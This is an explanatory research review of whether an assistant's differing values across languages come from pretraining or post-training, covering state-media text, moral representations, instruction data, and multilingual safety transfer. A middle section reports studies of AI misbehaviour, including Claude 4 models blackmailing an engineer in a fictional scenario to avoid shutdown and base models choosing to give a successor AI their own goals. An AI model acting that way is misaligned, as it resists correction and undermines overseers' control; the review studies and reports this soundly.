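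There is convincing evidence that state-coordinated text influences language models, but much weaker evidence of how large that influence is. Such text is common in open Chinese data, commercial models have memorized some of it, and training on it can make a model more favourable to the government. But the training experiment shows only what the text can do in a small model, and the commercial audits measure the combined effect of everything that differs between languages. Neither shows how much of the 84% for GPT-4o would remain if its developers had removed all state-coordinated text. An outside researcher could estimate this by training two open models on the same multilingual corpus, with and without that text, and giving both the same post-training.

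The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence language models this way. State media also reach the answers through web search. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, reports that many major Western news sites charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media are usually free (FDD, 2026). Models that search the web therefore often direct users to state media, and removing those outlets from the training data wouldn't change that.

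## Whether value differences come from pretraining or later training

Training on scripted Chinese news changed a model's answers about China's government, and the change survived fine-tuning. This may not hold for values in general, because developers do most of their deliberate work on values in post-training. There are two main accounts of why an assistant expresses different values in different languages. On the inheritance account, the model learns the values it expresses in each language from that language's pretraining text, and post-training only partly changes them. On the uneven-training account, post-training sets the values, but it works less well in languages with little data.

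Anthropic has raised the possibility that differences in Claude's values between languages could come from either pretraining or later training. Its constitution, which describes the values it wants Claude to express, doesn't specify how they should vary between languages, so a difference is not necessarily a failure of training.

### What each account predicts

If models get their values from pretraining text, a base model should already express different values in different languages. The assistant built from it should keep those differences, though post-training may shrink them. In a language with little text, the model's answers should reflect either the text that exists, such as scripture, or values carried over from English.

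If uneven post-training causes the value differences between languages, the base model's values need not differ between languages. Differences should appear or grow during post-training, and the assistant should stay closest to its base model in the languages with the least post-training data.

A simple formula shows how the two causes combine:

assistant's score = base model's score + r × (target − base model's score)

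Here r is the share of the distance to the developers' target that post-training covers. Suppose the target is 80 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Invented case | Base model, English and Swahili | r, English and Swahili | Assistant, English and Swahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance only | 40 and 30 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 60 and 55 | 5 |
| Uneven training only | 40 and 40 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 76 and 60 | 16 |
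| Both | 40 and 30 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 76 and 55 | 21 |

In all three cases the assistant scores lower in Swahili, so testing only the assistant can't reveal the cause. The last case also shows that the accounts are compatible, because where post-training has little effect, the answers mostly reflect pretraining. Claude's warmth in Hindi and Arabic fits either account, since both languages have less text online than English or Russian, and that text is probably of a different kind.

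### Moral concepts before and after post-training

Base models are hard to survey. Labat and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B answered multiple-choice questions almost at random. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by examining the internal states of seven base models and the post-trained version of each. It used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

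For each of these five foundations, they gave a model about 200 short scenarios and averaged its internal states. They then subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a direction that represents the foundation, such as loyalty. Finally, they gave the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far along the direction each post fell.

In every base model, the posts for each moral foundation were distinguishable from a baseline of ordinary social norms, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training "rewires" it. However, they measured each distance at the layer that separated the posts best, and at 0.16 standard deviations the two groups overlap almost completely.

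Post-training affected model families differently. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen 2.5 7B. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state along one of the directions, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted accordingly. After post-training, the same push had a larger effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and a smaller one in the Qwen models.

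This is good evidence that base models have moral concepts, but a model can distinguish loyalty from fairness without favouring either. The main analysis doesn't compare languages, so it can't show whether a base model's concepts differ between, say, English and Hindi.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) comes closer to measuring values, because it tests whether models prioritize a cultural norm or someone's personal preference. Post-training moved Llama the most towards personal preference and Qwen slightly, while it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. Post-training can change which values a model prioritizes, and the direction depends on the developer's methods and data.

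Some behaviour hardly appears before post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied irrelevant cues that can sway a model's answer, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. Base models almost never followed these cues. Their internal states contained a weak trace of the tendency, and post-training made that trace three to five times stronger.

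The same paper points out that post-trained models can influence pretraining text, which complicates all such comparisons. Alibaba, for example, used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter the pretraining text for Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. A base model trained on such text may already have learned some of an assistant's values, so a value difference between languages in a recent base model could still come from the post-training of an older model.

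### How instruction examples set a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with multiple-choice questions by having models write their answers. They asked base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and repeated the questions at many points during post-training. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

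The first step was instruction tuning on either the English part of WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and replies written by a language model. On immigration, WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

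These changes match the stances in the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views. A developer who takes Hindi examples from one source and English examples from another could therefore accidentally give a model different values in the two languages, even with plenty of data in both. Neither main account covers this third possible cause.

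Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training afterwards changes little, because the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets usually take the same stance. Their results include some sizeable exceptions. The SimPO method raised support on climate change by 0.27. The DPO method raised support on immigration by 0.53 when they used a dataset they had built with paired replies that took opposite stances.

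Google DeepMind's 2026 post *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar pattern in a much larger model family. Its researchers gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only instruction tuning, then compared them with the released models. The two sets behaved similarly on tests that included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at programming. The researchers limit their conclusion to Gemini. The result suggests that reinforcement learning isn't the main source of these behaviours, but it doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning, or the effects of one language from those of another.

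### Swapping the instruction data

A more direct way to separate the stages is to train different base models on the same instructions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), using two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

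They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. One is the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They treated each model's scores as a list of 32 numbers and measured the distances between these lists.

| How the researchers grouped the models | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
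| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

Pretraining seems to matter more here, but models with the same base still differed a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the effect of the base model isn't due to its text alone. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation than full fine-tuning but may limit how far the instructions can change a model. Their check on fully fine-tuned models reduces this concern.

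This conclusion seems to contradict that of Bhatia and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. WildChat and Alpaca contain many replies that take or avoid a stance on social questions. Ordinary instruction data contains far fewer examples that would teach or remove a framing effect. A plausible reading of both studies is that post-training largely determines the behaviour its examples cover, while the effects of pretraining remain visible in other behaviour.

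This reading also fits the survey in eight European languages, where models' answers varied less on gender equality than on work and family duties.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Researchers can test whether pretraining text can affect values after post-training by changing only that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with text about AI. They trained four English-language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens each. One got ordinary web text, and another got text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

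Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it either the developers' goals or the AI's own. Some questions used situations like those in the synthetic documents, while the others tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful or disloyal action.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | New situations |
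|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the 45% and 51% may mostly mean that the models had no clear preference. The effect of the documents about well-behaved AI is much larger and also holds in new situations.

All four models then went through the same instruction and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. This is strong evidence that the effects of pretraining text can survive post-training. They may have survived so well partly because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about harmful requests and toxic language, not about AI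 systems seeking power or deceiving people.

After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Harsher views in a language's pretraining text therefore needn't produce an assistant with harsher views.

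Timing also mattered less than one might expect. The rate after post-training was 15.2% when documents about good behaviour were added only in the last 1% of base training, and 13.2% when they were present throughout. But Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety examples were ordinary chats, but in the scenario Claude acted on its own and used software tools. They suggest that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when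 the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Training models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

The researchers also compared kinds of training examples. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. How far post-training carries over to new situations therefore depends on what the examples teach as well as how many there are.

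A language with few safety examples could be a gap of the same kind. If so, Claude's answers in that language would rely more on pretraining, and both accounts would be partly right. But Kutasov and colleagues print only English prompts and replies, and Tice and colleagues trained English models, so neither study tests this idea.

### Two studies of older models

Earlier researchers had changed a model's political leaning with pretraining text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They placed each model on a scale from −10 (socially liberal) to 10 (socially conservative), based on its responses to a political questionnaire.

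Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. The average shift was 1.60 for Reddit text and 0.64 for news. Adding more text and repeating it more times didn't push the model to either extreme.

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation, and the political text each version had been trained on still affected its performance. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version scored slightly higher, at 86.9 compared with 86.2. Left-leaning versions were also better at detecting misinformation from right-leaning media, while right-leaning versions were better at detecting it from left-leaning media.

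The differences are small, and the text was American and in English. Still, the study shows that opinions in pretraining text can influence a model's behavior on a later task even when the training for that task is identical. The same may not happen after the extensive post-training of a modern assistant.

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, compared languages directly by testing separate models for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German, and one multilingual model, XLM-R. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I smile?" and found the main direction along which each model's representations of these questions differed. They used a verb's position along this direction as its moral score.

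The scores from the five separate models agreed closely, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.92. Within XLM-R, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. German and English agreed more in XLM-R (0.95) than in the separate models (0.89), which may reflect English influence on German. Arabic and Czech agreed less in XLM-R (0.78, compared with 0.89). XLM-R was trained on the least text in these two languages, so it may have represented them poorly.

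This close agreement between separate models trained on different text suggests that inheritance produces only small differences, at least for simple actions. But Hämmerl and colleagues had to fine-tune the models before the method worked reliably, and they used translations of a single English dataset, which could have made the models more alike. They also found, as did later surveys of assistants, that the differences between languages didn't necessarily match differences between their speakers.

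### Whether safety training in one language reaches others

The uneven-training account depends on how well post-training carries over between languages. Most of the evidence is about safety, which researchers usually measure by how often a model complies with harmful requests.

Safety training can carry over even to languages that are absent from its examples. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safer behaviour still appeared in Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali when each was left out of the training data in turn. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that safety training in English alone also made models that process images and text safer in other languages.

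Both methods, however, target parts of the network that several languages share. *One Anchor for All* trains only neurons that respond to safety in both English and other languages. Ordinary post-training, which can change all the weights, may carry over less well to other languages.

Other results show that coverage is uneven. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) includes models that received safety examples only in languages with abundant data. In two tests after this training, harmful prompts succeeded against Gemma 2 9B 43% and 23% of the time. The rates for two other models ranged from 7% to 22%. These rates depend on how safe each model was beforehand as well as on the training itself.

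*MPO* (2025) reports that earlier methods for transferring skills between languages often did worse in languages with little data. Its own method measures how much more strongly a model favours a safe reply over an unsafe one in its strongest language, then trains the model to match that gap in other languages. Using Arabic, Swahili or Bengali as the reference instead did not meaningfully improve safety. This supports the idea that safety training works best in a model's dominant language.

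Training a model to give consistent answers across languages can also improve its accuracy more in one language than another. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the agreement between Qwen 2.5 7B's English and Chinese answers from 68.9 to 72.3. Qwen's accuracy rose by 3.9 points in English but only 0.9 in Chinese, while Gemma 3 12B's rose more in Chinese (1.9 points) than in English (0.5). The questions tested knowledge, and the paper warns that enforcing agreement too strictly could erase legitimate cultural differences.

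Refusing to provide a weapon recipe is also narrower than judging how much a child owes an ageing parent. Developers everywhere want models to refuse such requests, and a model can learn to do so as a single rule. Evidence that refusals carry over into Nepali is therefore little help in judging whether an assistant's other values do too.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) studied finished assistants and found few statistically significant differences in values between English and Chinese prompts for most models. It suggests that models may present the same values to every user. Post-training that carries over well between languages would produce this result, but so would pretraining text that expresses similar values in both. Both languages also have plenty of data, so the uneven-training account can easily explain the lack of differences.

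*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested how accurately models judge values in text. GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 26 points between its best and worst languages, and Claude Opus 4.6's by less than 12. Accuracy didn't simply follow the amount of data in each language. Qwen 3.5 Plus did poorly in English but better than the other models in Thai, and Claude Opus 4.5 did well in Urdu while Opus 4.6 did badly. The paper attributes such differences to the distribution of training data but didn't test this, and it measured how well models recognise values rather than which values they express.

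### Where the balance lies

Experiments support both accounts, but almost all of them were done in English. The experiments with documents about AI show that pretraining text can have a lasting effect on an assistant. Instruction tuning can also change a model's stances within a few hundred or thousand steps. Most plausibly, pretraining gives a model default stances in each language, and post-training replaces them on the topics and in the languages that its examples cover.

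That view doesn't show how much each stage contributes to a particular difference, such as Claude's warmth in Hindi. Warmth may depend heavily on instruction examples, since they teach a model how to address users. Views on family duties may depend more on pretraining, because developers have less reason to train them. Both suggestions are guesses until someone measures the same model at both stages.

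Several comparisons seem to be missing from the published research:

- **Base model and assistant in several languages.** Bhatia and colleagues' method of judging written answers would work for this, but they used it only in English.
- **The same base model with different post-training languages.** Researchers could give one copy English examples and another the same examples in many languages, then compare values as well as refusals.
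- **The same instructions on base models with different language mixtures.** Itzhak and colleagues' swap has this design, but their base models don't isolate the effect of language.
- **Values before and after continued pretraining in one language.** Feng and colleagues measured political leaning this way in English, and the experiment with scripted Chinese news measured favourability towards a government. Jinnai's comparison of moral judgement before and after Japanese pretraining comes closest, but the Japanese version had also received different post-training. A broad survey of values would need identical post-training for both versions, and a third model with the same amount of extra English text.
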